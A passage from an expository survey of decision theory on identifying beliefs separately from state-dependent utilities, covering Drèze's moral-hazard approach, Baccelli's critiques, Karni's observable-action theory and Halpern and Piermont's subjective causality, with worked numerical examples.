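The axioms exclude some forms of state-dependent utility. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) illustrates this with a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife would like to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. If she lives, his utility for £*x* is *x*.

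Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely, and that her death would make him more cautious, changing his utility for £*x* from *x* to √*x*. Let *E* be an event with a probability of 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. With £100 at stake, he would rather bet on *E* (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). With £9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5) than on *E* (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). Which event he prefers to bet on depends on the size of the prize, which violates P4. If her death would instead make him prefer less money to more, he would violate P3.

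A man might believe that his wife's operation has a one-half chance of success, but expect to enjoy money only half as much if it fails. He would satisfy every axiom, yet his bets would match those of someone who gives success a probability of two thirds. His wife might agree to the operation because of the higher figure.

Ramsey's method doesn't solve this problem either. It starts with an ethically neutral proposition, but an experimenter can't tell whether a proposition is neutral just by seeing that a subject is indifferent between a bet on it and the reverse bet. Baccelli objects that Ramsey, like Savage, has to assume that the problem doesn't arise.

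### Letting the agent influence the events

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze found a possible solution in his 1958 doctoral thesis. He published a preview in French in 1961 and the complete model in 1987, in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*. The idea is to have the agent bet on events that it can influence. Decision theorists call this moral hazard, though they don't mean that anyone is cheating. The term comes from insurance, where a householder with generous fire cover may take less care to prevent a fire.

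The method doesn't work for bets on the weather, as Drèze acknowledged. Suppose instead that the council is about to decide whether to close the village school. The farmer thinks the school has a 0.5 chance of staying open if she does nothing and a 0.75 chance if she writes to the council. Writing is no trouble to her, and for now suppose that she doesn't care about the school itself. An observer offers her bets on the council's decision but doesn't see whether she writes.

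Let Π be the set of probabilities she can bring about. Here it contains (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), with the chance that the school stays open given first. Drèze's agent values a bet *b* at the highest expected utility it can reach:

*V*(*b*) = max over *π* in Π of Σ *π*(*s*) × *u*(*b*(*s*)).

A prize with a utility of 12 that the farmer receives only if the school stays open is worth 9 to her, because she will write to the council. The same prize is worth 6 to her if she receives it only when the school closes, because then she will not write.

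Suppose the observer now tries a rival reading of her choices. He multiplies her probability that the school stays open by *a* and her probability that it closes by *b*, and divides the utilities in the two states by the same numbers. The expected utility of each bet is unchanged, but the new figures are probabilities only if they add up to 1. For an agent with no influence, whose only probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), this gives the single equation 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 1, which has endless solutions, such as *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 4/3. The farmer's letter adds a second equation:

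- 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 1
- 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* = 1.

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.25*a* = 0.25*b*, so *a* and *b* are equal and must both be 1. With *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 4/3, the pair (0.75, 0.25) would become (1/2, 1/3), which adds up to only 5/6. Ordinary bets don't determine the exchange rate between utilities in the two states. The farmer's influence does, because when she makes one outcome more likely, she makes the other less likely by the same amount.

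Her influence also reveals how much she cares about the school. Suppose that its staying open adds *k* to her utility, whatever she wins. Without influence, this has no more effect on her bets than the flood had on her choice of crop. With influence, she will write to the council even when a bet pays her more if the school closes, as long as the extra utility from winning is less than *k*. When she would write, she trades three units of utility if the school closes for one if it stays open, but when she wouldn't, she trades them one for one. The rate changes where the extra utility from winning equals *k*, so the observer can find *k* from her bets.

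### The theorem and its assumptions

With more than two states, the agent needs more kinds of influence. Baccelli proves a general version of the result and credits its main insight to Drèze's 1961 paper. We can write each set of probabilities the agent would bring about as a vector, with one number for each state. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. If the agent's vectors include as many linearly independent ones as there are states, no rival state-dependent reading fits its choices.

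The proof is the same calculation with more unknowns. Give each state *s* a multiplier *m*(*s*) for its probability. Every vector *p* then requires

Σ *p*(*s*) × *m*(*s*) = 1.

Setting every multiplier to 1 always solves the equations. If there are *n* states and *n* independent vectors, this is the only solution, because there are *n* independent equations in *n* unknowns. With fewer independent vectors, there are other solutions, including some with multipliers close enough to 1 to keep all the probabilities positive.

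Baccelli gives two examples with three states. In the first, the probability vectors are (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5), which are linearly independent, so only the original reading fits the agent's choices. In the second, they are (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4), which are not independent because the third state is three times as likely as the first in every vector. Multiplying the probabilities of the three states by 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). These fit the agent's choices equally well, but they make the first and third states equally likely.

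To prove the theorem, Baccelli assumes that finitely many vectors can describe the agent's influence, and that there is a best bet and a worst bet. These assumptions are mostly for mathematical convenience, but other assumptions limit which agents the theorem covers.

Every state must have a positive probability under every vector, which excludes full control, where the agent could rule a state out. This requirement also avoids a difficulty with agents that ignore their payoffs in some state. If Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that no sum of money mattered to him, he would bet as if her death were impossible. An observer could not tell from his bets whether he thinks she is sure to live or would not care what he won if she died.

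Exerting influence must also either leave the agent's utility unchanged or lower it by the same amount whatever the agent does. In the previous section, by contrast, the farmer paid for influence, and the amount she paid was the evidence. If writing to the council lowered her utility by 1, she would write only for bets where writing gained her more than that. An observer who didn't know about this loss could misread her choices. Economists who study moral hazard usually assume that effort lowers utility, so the condition excludes most of the cases that interest them. Karni's own theory allows actions to lower utility by different amounts, but assumes that the observer can see what the agent does.

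Finally, the utility of a payoff must not depend on which bet it belongs to. Without this assumption, the observer could use different multipliers for different bets. He could suppose that the farmer has no influence and always gives the school a 0.5 chance. For bets that pay more if it stays open, he could then multiply her utility by 1.5 if it does and by 0.5 if it closes, since

0.5 × 1.5*x* + 0.5 × 0.5*y* = 0.75*x* + 0.25*y*.

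He could leave her utility unchanged for all other bets. This would fit all her choices but attribute quite different beliefs to her. Baccelli's later paper *Expected Utility in 3D* describes dependence on the bet as a second dimension, alongside state-dependence, along which infinitely many representations fit the same preferences.

Baccelli doubts that utility which depends on the bet in this way has any clear interpretation, but the farmer who felt guilty about causing a drought suggests one. The bet on offer affects what she does, and what she does may affect how she feels about her winnings. Suppose she could also write to the council in favour of closing the school, and did so to win a bet. She might enjoy the money less than if the school had closed without her involvement. An observer who ignored her guilt would then attribute its effects to her beliefs.

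### Influence over every state may not be enough

Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, prove that an observer can uniquely identify the set of attainable probabilities if it is full-dimensional, but only partly identify it otherwise. The same holds, to the same extent, for the utilities. In their 2004 revision of the survey for a handbook, they added that the set is full-dimensional if and only if the agent believes it can influence the probability of every state. Drèze gave much the same explanation of the condition in 2018.

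*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that this holds in only one direction. If the set is full-dimensional, the agent can influence every state, but the agent can also influence every state when the set is not full-dimensional. The paper's counterexample has three states, and the first and third always have the same probability.

Suppose that if the school closes, a committee will send the children either to the school in the east or to the one in the west. The farmer thinks these equally likely whatever she does. Listing the states as east, open and west, her probabilities are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) if she does nothing and (0.125, 0.75, 0.125) if she writes. By writing, she changes the probability of all three states. But the observer can halve the first probability, leave the second alone and multiply the third by 1.5:

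| | If she does nothing | If she writes | Utility of a payoff (east, open, west) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reading | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.125, 0.75, 0.125 | *u*, *u*, *u* |
| Rival reading | 0.125, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.0625, 0.75, 0.1875 | 2*u*, *u*, ⅔*u* |

Each bet has the same value on both readings. On the rival reading, she thinks the west is three times as likely as the east, and money is worth three times as much to her if the children go east. More letters to the council would not help the observer tell the readings apart, because even if they gave her finer influence over whether the school stays open, they would never shift probability between east and west. She would also need some influence over the committee. The observer still learns her probability that the school stays open, because it is the same on every rival reading.

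### Information can do some of the same work

Drèze shows that information can sometimes fill such a gap. In his example, a sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds over the Atlantic. The storm may miss him, hit him and do minor damage, or hit him and bring down his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew would make losing the mast less likely but would not affect the storm's path. Tomorrow's forecast will report whether the storm is heading west, away from his route, or north, across it.

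Having a crew isn't enough to separate all his probabilities from his utilities, because it never changes the chance that the storm misses him. But he can also state in advance which bets he would choose after each forecast. Suppose he is sure to be safe if the storm heads west. If it heads north, his chances of minor damage and of losing the mast are each 0.5 without a crew, and 0.75 and 0.25 with one. The western forecast fixes the multiplier for a safe crossing at 1. After the northern forecast, the other two multipliers must satisfy the same pair of equations as the farmer's, so they are also 1.

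For this to work, the observer has to know how likely each forecast is, so Drèze takes those probabilities from the weather office. If the observer had to infer them from the sailor's choices, they would be another set of unknown beliefs to separate from utilities. Drèze also assumes that the observer can see whether the sailor takes a crew, and that having a crew doesn't change the sailor's preferences between payoffs once the outcome is settled.

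### Is influence necessary?

Drèze and Rustichini claimed in 2004 that an observer can separate an agent's probabilities from its state-dependent utilities only to the extent that the agent can influence the states. Drèze had similarly written in 1961 that an observer could define a subjective probability precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker".

Baccelli rejects the claim by applying the same theorem to agents with no influence. The proof relies on the agent using different probabilities for different bets, which it might do for reasons other than influence. For example, in Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility model, the agent is unsure which probabilities are right, so it considers a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the one that gives the lowest expected utility.

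Suppose the farmer's neighbour can't influence the council and thinks only that the school's chance of staying open is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75. If he is cautious in the model's sense, he values a prize of 12 if the school stays open at 6, using the 0.5 chance of staying open, and the same prize if it closes at 3, using the 0.75 chance. These choices involve both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), so a rival reading would need multipliers that satisfy the farmer's two equations, and again only 1 and 1 do. Under the theorem's other assumptions, his choices reveal his set of probabilities even though he can't influence the result.

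The same holds for some other models, including Choquet expected utility, in which a state's weight depends on how its payoff ranks among the bet's payoffs. It even holds for Drèze's own formula, because an optimist who had no influence but judged every bet by the most favourable probabilities in the set would make the same choices as Drèze's agent.

Baccelli's argument seems correct, but it helps an observer less than it might appear to. Savage's ideal rational agent maximises expected utility. If such an agent has no influence over events, it uses the same probabilities for every bet, so the original problem remains. Many decision theorists also doubt that the set of probabilities in a maxmin model represents only beliefs. If an observer infers the set from the neighbour's choices, a wide set may reflect his dislike of uncertainty as well as his ignorance of the council.

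Baccelli raises a related worry. An observer who recovers the farmer's two probabilities learns that she thinks the school's chance is 0.5 if she does one thing and 0.75 if she does another, but not which figure applies if she does nothing. She might be able to raise the chance from 0.5 by writing in support of the school, or lower it from 0.75 by writing against it. Baccelli concludes that influence replaces one identification problem with another. That seems too harsh if the aim is to learn what she wants, since both explanations imply the same utilities. But it is a serious objection if the aim is to use her as an expert, for example when a parent wants her opinion of the school's prospects if nobody interferes.

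### What can go wrong with the wrong pair

An observer who only wants to predict which bets an agent will choose can use any pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the agent's choices, because all such pairs give the same predictions. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) shows that someone who uses the wrong pair to design incentives can end up worse off.

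In their example, a producer hires an advertising agent to promote a concert. Demand may be high, moderate or low. A narrow campaign lowers the agent's utility by 1. A wide one lowers it by 3 but rules out low demand, without changing the relative chances of the other two states. Both parties think the three states are equally likely under the narrow campaign, but neither knows that the other thinks so. The producer cannot see which campaign the agent runs and cannot make him pay her anything.

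The agent's utility for a payment of *w* dollars is √*w*, multiplied by a number that depends on demand. He envies the producer, so he enjoys his pay more when she earns less. She has seen how he bets but assumes that his utility doesn't depend on the state, so she mistakes his envy for pessimism:

| Demand | Producer's revenue | Agent's probability | Multiplier on his utility | Probability she ascribes to him |
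|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $200 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | $100 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Low | $30 | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

She wants him to run the wide campaign, so she offers him *w* if demand turns out high or moderate and nothing if it is low. Since she thinks he gives low demand a probability of one half, she expects him to run the wide campaign if

√*w* − 3 ≥ ½√*w* − 1,

which holds when *w* is at least 16. She offers $16 and expects to keep $134 on average. But his actual expected utility is 2⅓ from the narrow campaign and 2 from the wide one, so he runs the narrow one. She then keeps about $99 on average, less than the $109 she would have kept if she had asked for the narrow campaign and paid him a flat $1. If she had known his true beliefs and utilities, she could have got the wide campaign by offering him a little over $23 on the same terms, and kept nearly $127.

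The producer can make a costly mistake even if she knows the agent's beliefs. In a second version of the example, envy adds 0, 1 or 2 to the agent's utility as demand goes from high to low. This doesn't change how much he values an extra dollar, so it doesn't affect his bets, and the producer infers his probabilities correctly. She calculates that $36 will get her the wide campaign and leave her with $114. But the agent again prefers the narrow one, by 4 to 3½, and she keeps only $86 on average. She misjudges how much he likes each state for its own sake, which matters once his choice of campaign can affect demand.

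Grant and Karni note that a large enough fine for low revenue would deter the agent from the narrow campaign whatever his beliefs and utilities. They exclude such fines because a producer often can't enforce them. The producer can't watch the agent at work, so she discovers her mistake only if revenue is low, which happens one time in three.

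## What does an observer learn when the agent's influence is hidden?

The concert producer could not watch her advertising agent at work, but she knew that he could affect demand. Someone who sees only an agent's bets may not know whether the agent can affect the outcome. Baccelli works out what such bets would look like, using the example of a manager who bets on promotions at her firm. Here the three candidates are Ann, Ben and Carla.

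- Ann works for the manager, who can give her any chance of promotion from 0 to 1.
- Ben works for a colleague who listens to the manager. By arguing for or against Ben, she can put his chance anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4.
- Carla works for someone the manager has never met, and her chance is 1/2 whatever the manager does.

The manager has control over Ann's promotion and influence over Ben's. Suppose for now that using this power costs her nothing, that she doesn't care who succeeds, and that each dollar is worth the same to her whatever happens. For every bet, she then does whatever gives her the highest expected winnings.

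### Traces in the bets

The manager values a $100 prize for Ben's success at $75, because she would then argue for him, and the same prize for his failure also at $75, because she would then argue against him. Someone with a single probability for Ben's success would value the two bets at $100 in total, but she values them at $150. Her total is $200 for the same bets on Ann and $100 for those on Carla.

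She would always rather bet on Ann than on Ben, and on Ben than on Carla, however large the prize. These preferences therefore don't violate Savage's axiom P4, even though the prize affects how likely she makes the event.

The manager does violate P3. If Ann's failure pays $50, the manager would rather have $100 than nothing for Ann's success. If Ann's failure pays $100, the manager doesn't mind whether Ann's success pays $50 or nothing, because she will make sure that Ann fails. Her indifference shows an observer that she can prevent Ann's success. If money meant nothing to her when Ann succeeds, she would be indifferent whatever Ann's failure paid. With Ben, she would still prefer the $50, for an expected $87.50 instead of $75, because she can't reduce his chance of success below 1/4.

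Another trace concerns Savage's sure-thing principle (P2). If two bets pay the same as each other when an event does not occur, changing that shared payoff should not change which one the agent prefers. In Baccelli's example, F and G pay the same as each other if Carla fails, and so do F′ and G′.

| Bet | Carla and Ann succeed | Only Carla succeeds | Only Ann succeeds | Both fail | Best expected payoff |
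|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 45, promoting Ann |
| G | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40, not promoting her |
| F′ | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50, not promoting her |
| G′ | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 75, not promoting her |

The manager prefers F to G but G′ to F′, although the two pairs differ only in what they pay if Carla fails. The new payoffs give the manager a strong reason not to promote Ann, and F′ pays nothing if Carla succeeds without Ann. The preference also reverses when Ben takes Ann's place. The values of F, G, F′ and G′ are then 37.5, 35, 45 and 57.5, respectively.

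The manager also dislikes hedging. Averaging a bet of $100 on Ben with a bet of $100 against him gives $50 for certain, and she prefers either bet to that. If an agent maximises expected utility with one fixed set of probabilities and is indifferent between two bets, it is just as happy with a bet that averages their utilities in every state. Averaging makes the manager worse off because her influence is worth more when the payoffs are further apart.

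### When to toss the coin

Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, offers a more direct test. An Olympic archer might not mind whether he stakes $100 on winning, on losing or on a coin landing heads. With $100,000 at stake, he might prefer to bet on losing, since he can always miss. To find out, we tell him that a coin toss will decide whether he gets the prize for winning or for losing, and ask whether he wants the coin tossed before or after the contest. If he insists on before, he presumably intends to use the result to decide whether to try to win or lose.

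For the manager, let a fair coin decide whether she holds a bet of $100 on Ben or $100 against him. If the coin falls before she speaks to her colleague, she argues for the side that pays her and expects $75. If it falls after the colleague has decided, she has an even chance of holding the winning bet whatever she said, so she expects $50. She would therefore pay up to $25 for an early toss. If she can move the chance between *l* and *h*, an early toss is worth

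½ × 100*h* + ½ × 100(1 − *l*) = 50 + 50(*h* − *l*),

so her price is half the prize multiplied by the width of her range. It would be $50 for Ann and nothing for Carla.

An agent who would pay nothing for an early toss may still have influence. Suppose that winning the contest is worth $5,000 to the archer in itself, and that he has a 0.4 chance of winning if he tries. With a prize of $100, he would try to win even if the prize were for losing, so an early toss is worth nothing to him. With a prize of $100,000, he would pay up to $19,000 for one. He would start to pay once the prize passed $5,000, so an observer who kept raising the prize would learn how much winning itself is worth to him.

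Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's standard theory, published in 1963, has an axiom that the agent doesn't care when the coin is tossed. Drèze's weaker axiom requires only that the agent never strictly prefers the later toss. He also requires that the timing not matter if one of the two possible bets pays the same whatever happens, since that bet gives the agent no reason to interfere. For agents that care only about their prizes, these axioms and the usual ones imply the maximising rule of the previous section.

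The requirement about constant bets also provides a control for the possibility that some people just like to hear news early. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) found that most of their subjects were indifferent to when they learned how much they would be able to consume, but a minority strongly preferred to know early. To check for this preference, an observer can let the coin decide between $50 for certain and $100 if Ben succeeds. The manager will argue for Ben in either case, so she expects $62.50 whether the coin is tossed early or late. If she still pays for an early toss, she is paying for something other than the chance to adapt her advice.

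The control may not catch every such taste. *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) shows that a wide class of preferences about the timing of news can be modelled as if the agent took a hidden action between pieces of news. An observer who sees only choices about timing may therefore infer a hidden action that the agent never took.

Drèze also excludes agents whose options depend on the prize, such as a nervous archer who shoots worse as the stakes rise.

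### An optimist with no influence

Ben's cousin also bets on the promotions but has no influence over them. He thinks Ben's chance could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and he judges each bet by the most favourable figure in that range. He therefore values a bet on Ben and a bet against Ben at $75 each, but a bet that pays the average of the two at $50. If he values a coin toss between two bets at the average of what they are worth to him, he will also pay $25 to have the coin tossed early. The manager brings about the most favourable probability in the range and the cousin assumes it, so the same formula gives the value of every bet for both.

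Baccelli uses this match to find axioms for hidden influence. Shiri Alon and David Schmeidler had already found axioms, within Savage's framework, for cautious agents like the farmer's neighbour in the previous section. If we reverse all the manager's preferences, we get the preferences of a cautious agent whose utilities have the opposite sign, because the highest expected value of *u* is minus the lowest expected value of −*u*. Only the axiom in favour of hedging has to change, to an axiom against hedging. Baccelli's result shows that Savage's framework can at least describe the bets of an agent whose actions affect the states, although some decision theorists, including James Joyce, hold that the framework makes sense only if actions have no such effect.

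To distinguish the manager from the cousin, an observer could offer the bets after Ben's boss has decided but before he has told anyone. This is a counterfactual probe because it removes the manager's opportunity to act without changing the bets. If the manager has a single probability for what her colleague decided, her values for the two bets will now add up to $100, while the cousin's will still add up to $150.

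The observer could also study many promotions like Ben's and decide by coin toss which side of each bet the manager holds. If she has the influence she thinks she has, candidates will succeed three times in four when she holds a bet on them and once in four when she holds a bet against them. The cousin's bets will make no difference. But a manager whose colleague politely ignored her would also have no influence, though she would bet as if she had it. Only the first test would distinguish this manager from the cousin.

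If exerting influence lowers the agent's utility, this can also affect her bets. Suppose that giving Ann a chance *p* of promotion lowers the manager's utility by 20*p*. If a bet pays $100 for success and nothing for failure, she prefers to bet on Ann, with a utility of 80, than on Carla, with a utility of 50. If it pays $50 for success and $40 for failure, she prefers to bet on Carla, by 45 to 40, because the extra $10 isn't worth the trouble of promoting Ann. This reversal violates P4, which the cousin would never do. But Mr Smith, the surgeon whose wife needed an operation, violated the same axiom because her death would have changed his attitude to money. So the violation lets the observer rule out the cousin's kind of optimism, but he can't be sure that he has found influence.

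### Watching what the agent does

Karni's theory covers burdensome actions, but it assumes the observer can see them. In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni 2007), the agent chooses an action and a bet together, as someone might go on a diet and buy life insurance at the same time.

Seeing the actions does not by itself reveal the agent's beliefs. In the previous section, rival readings failed because their probabilities did not add up to 1. Karni allows for the possibility that an action changes how much the agent's winnings matter to her, and this gives the observer a way to repair them. Let *p*(*s*; *a*) be the probability of state *s* after action *a*, and let *m*(*s*) be any positive multipliers. Write *M*(*a*) for the sum of *m*(*s*) × *p*(*s*; *a*) over the states. Then

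Σ *p*(*s*; *a*) × *u*(*b*(*s*)) = *M*(*a*) × Σ [*m*(*s*) × *p*(*s*; *a*) / *M*(*a*)] × [*u*(*b*(*s*)) / *m*(*s*)].

The new probabilities add up to 1 for every action, and *M*(*a*) becomes part of the agent's utility.

Karni's solution is to observe how the agent responds to news. Suppose the manager must send her colleague either a long letter for Ben, which lowers her utility by 5, or a short note against him, which does not affect her utility. Before she writes, she will hear a rumour about Ben that is equally likely to be good or bad. With the letter, his chance of success is 0.75 whatever the rumour. With the note, it is 0.4 after a good rumour and 0.1 after a bad one, which averages 0.25. Suppose also that the rival reading uses a multiplier of 2 if Ben succeeds and 1 if he fails.

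| | Letter for Ben | Note against him |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's chance before the rumour, original reading | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ben's chance before the rumour, rival reading | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Ben's chance after a good rumour, original reading | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Ben's chance after a good rumour, rival reading | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Value of a flat $100 before the rumour, either reading | 95 | 100 |
| Value of a flat $100 after a good rumour, original reading | 95 | 100 |
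| Value of a flat $100 after a good rumour, rival reading | 95 | 89 |

On the original reading, a manager with a flat payment of $100 has no stake in Ben's promotion and sends the short note whatever she hears. An observer who accepted the rival reading would expect her to switch to the long letter after a good rumour. That reading also implies that the probability of a good rumour is 0.56 if she later sends the note and 0.5 if she later sends the letter, even though she hears the rumour before she writes.

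Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, uses the same idea to identify what he calls constant utility bets, which leave the agent equally well off whichever event occurs. While the agent holds such a bet, news doesn't change how she ranks the actions, because the actions then differ only in how unpleasant they are. If a dollar were worth half as much to the manager when Ben succeeded, a constant utility bet would pay her $200 if he succeeded and $100 if he failed. Karni's observer can therefore test whether a flat payment has the same utility in every state, which Savage had to assume.

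For the test to work, the news must change the agent's beliefs but not her tastes, and the actions and possible news must be varied enough to rule out every rival interpretation. Constant utility bets must also exist, and they don't if, for example, no sum of money could make up for the death of Mr Smith's wife. Actions that cost money are a further problem because they may change the agent's attitude to risk. *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni, 2013) extends the theory to cover them.

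Misjudging an agent's beliefs and preferences may do no harm until new information arrives. In an example from Karni's 2007 paper, a boat owner wants his skipper to train the crew hard for a race between three boats. He assumes the skipper shares his probabilities, including a 2/3 chance of winning after hard training. The skipper puts that chance at 0.3, and cares about the result in a way the owner has missed. The first contract still works, because the owner's assumptions describe the skipper's choices correctly. Then another boat withdraws, and the owner writes a new contract that he expects to leave him with about 758 on average. But the skipper thinks hard training mainly prevents third place, which is no longer possible. He accepts the contract and trains the crew lightly, which leaves the owner with an average of only about 574 by the owner's probabilities.

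### Belief about the world, or about one's own efforts?

Baccelli's worry about the farmer's two figures for the school applies equally to the manager's 3/4 and 1/4, which describe Ben's prospects given what she does about them. Because the manager herself decides whether to promote Ann, her beliefs about the world can't be separated, even in principle, from her beliefs about her own efforts. They can in principle be separated in Ben's case, but the observer needs a principled way to pick out a single probability.

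Karni can reply that his observer sees the actions, so he can include doing nothing among them and find the corresponding probability. This seems a good answer if doing nothing is neutral, but it may not be, since a colleague who expected a recommendation could take the manager's silence as a bad sign. Karni's theory also yields some probabilities that don't depend on the agent's actions, but Baccelli points out that these concern the news she receives, not the events she can influence.

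In other work, Karni changes what counts as a state. A state could specify, for example, that Ben will succeed if the manager recommends him and fail if she doesn't. Her beliefs about such states need not depend on what she does, though Baccelli warns that this changes the meaning of "action-independent". The change doesn't seem a serious loss for an observer who wants to know how Ben would do without her help. The observer can add up the probabilities of all the states in which Ben would succeed without it.

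None of this helps when the actions are hidden. Karni has written that agents know which actions they can take and have definite preferences about them, even if no one else can observe those actions. Baccelli fairly replies that this fits badly with a theory valued mainly for what it lets an observer learn.

Drèze's observer can't see the manager's actions, but he could offer her bets at two times. He offers the first bets while she can still influence promotions like Ben's, and learns from her choices how much money is worth to her if the candidate succeeds and if the candidate fails. For a similar promotion, he then waits until her colleague has made the decision before telling her about any bet. Suppose he learned from the earlier bets that a dollar is worth twice as much to her if the candidate fails, and she is now indifferent between $100 for success and $100 for failure. If *p* is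 her probability that the candidate succeeded, then *p* = 2(1 − *p*), so *p* is 2/3. This is how likely she thinks success was when no bet affected how she used her influence.

This procedure assumes that her tastes are the same on both occasions and she and the observer both know when the colleague decided. Baccelli's objection therefore still holds for an observer who has only the bets. The procedure also can't recover such a belief about Ann, because once the manager has decided, she knows the result.

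## What do choices among interventions show about an agent's view of cause and effect?

The farmer will pay a pilot to seed the clouds, but she won't pay anyone to turn the needle of her barometer to "rain". The needle is a good sign of wet weather, perhaps a better one than a seeding aircraft, so what she will pay can't depend only on which things she has seen occur together. An observer who knows that she wants rain can infer that she thinks seeding affects the weather and moving the needle doesn't. Until now the observer has mostly taken the agent's view of cause and effect as given, but here he has to infer it from her choices.

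The observer can't learn much from two prices. The agent may think that air pressure moves both the barometer's needle and the weather, or that rain moves the needle. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows when an observer can use an agent's ranking of interventions to recover her whole subjective causal model, meaning her view of which variables affect which.

### A ranking of interventions

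Suppose a model has three variables: the air pressure (low or high), the barometer needle (at "rain" or "fair") and the weather in June (wet or dry). The pressure is exogenous, meaning that factors outside the model determine it and nobody can intervene on it. The needle and the June weather are endogenous. Each has its own equation, and its value may depend on the pressure and on the other endogenous variable.

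A simple intervention sets the needle, June's weather or both to chosen values, or changes nothing. For example, cloud seeding that never failed would count as making June wet. Interventions may also be conditional, as in "if the pressure is high, make June wet, and otherwise do nothing". A preference over interventions is a ranking of all simple and conditional interventions.

Suppose the farmer thinks low pressure moves the barometer's needle to "rain" and makes June wet, while high pressure moves it to "fair" and makes June dry. A wet June adds 10 to her utility, and a barometer reading that matches the weather adds 1.

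| Intervention in a high-pressure year | What she expects | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | "fair", dry | 1 |
| Turn the needle to "rain" | "rain", dry | 0 |
| Turn the needle to "rain" and keep June dry | "rain", dry | 0 |
| Make June wet | "fair", wet | 10 |
| Make June wet and keep the needle at "fair" | "fair", wet | 10 |
| Make June wet and turn the needle to "rain" | "rain", wet | 11 |

An observer can work out an agent's causal model just from how she ranks interventions, by noting which steps she treats as redundant. If someone turns the barometer needle to "rain", she doesn't mind whether he also keeps June dry, but she would much prefer him to make June wet. She must therefore think that June stays dry when someone moves the needle, because if she thought the needle brought rain, making June wet would be the redundant step. Similarly, if someone makes June wet, she doesn't mind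 whether he also keeps the needle at "fair", so she doesn't think that rain moves the needle. In a low-pressure year, she would treat different steps as redundant, which shows that she thinks the pressure affects both the needle and the rain.

### The theorem

Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's ranking of interventions satisfies five axioms exactly when it fits some causal model with probabilities for the exogenous variables and a utility function.

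1. **Cancellation.** Her rankings must add up. For example, seeding only at low pressure and seeding only at high pressure together involve the same seeding as always seeding and never seeding. So if she likes seeding only at low pressure at least as much as always seeding, she must like never seeding at least as much as seeding only at high pressure.
2. **Model uniqueness.** For each setting of the exogenous variables, at most one complete description of the world matters to her choices. She may be unsure about the pressure but not about what follows from it.
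3. **Definiteness.** After any intervention, every other endogenous variable has some value that it would be redundant to set.
4. **Centeredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
5. **Recursivity.** Influence never runs in a circle.

The proof starts from an earlier result by Lawrence Blume, David Easley and Halpern. Cancellation lets an observer assign numbers to the results of interventions so that the totals match the agent's ranking, though these numbers involve no causal structure yet. The redundant steps then show which variables affect which. Because the causal influences form no circles, the observer can list the exogenous variables first and then place each other variable after those that affect it.

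He next ranks complete descriptions of the world by how close they are to the actual one. Suppose his list is pressure, needle, June, and in the actual world the pressure is high, the needle is at "fair" and June is dry. Four descriptions have the needle at "rain". The two with low pressure differ from the actual world at the first variable, so they are further away. Of the other two, the one with a dry June is closer, because keeping June dry is redundant once someone has turned the needle. Halpern and Piermont prove that the agent is indifferent between an intervention and setting every endogenous variable to its value in the closest description where the intervention has taken effect.

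The observer can now work out the equations in the order of the list. In this example, June is dry whenever the pressure is high, regardless of where the needle points. The probability of high pressure comes from the weight that high-pressure years have in her ranking, and the utility of a description comes from the number assigned to ending up in the situation it describes.

### What the ranking leaves open

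The causal model is unique if and only if the ranking also satisfies a stronger form of Definiteness, which requires exactly one value of each variable to be redundant. Suppose the farmer stopped caring whether her barometer was right. Once someone had made June wet, she would treat both keeping the needle at "fair" and turning it to "rain" as redundant. A model in which rain moves the needle would then fit her choices as well as the true one. If she doesn't care about a variable's value, an observer can't learn from her choices whether she thinks another variable affects it.

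Even when an agent's choices determine a unique causal model, they may not determine unique probabilities. An observer can assign a different probability to low pressure and rescale the agent's utilities at each pressure to fit the same choices. This is the problem of state-dependent utility again, and influence can't solve it here because no intervention changes the pressure. The problem doesn't affect the causal model, because each test for a redundant step compares results at the same pressure.

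The theorem also assumes that she cares only about the final values of the variables. If she enjoyed adjusting the barometer, she would rather set the needle to its current position than do nothing. That preference would violate Centeredness, so the observer could at least detect the problem.

The assumption that she is certain of the equations is a bigger problem, because a real farmer may doubt that seeding works. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, allow an agent to spread its belief over several causal models. Halpern and Piermont's observer could instead treat whether seeding works as another exogenous variable. But he would then need to know how she ranks plans such as "seed if seeding works", which nobody could carry out without knowing whether seeding works.

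### Using bets or data instead

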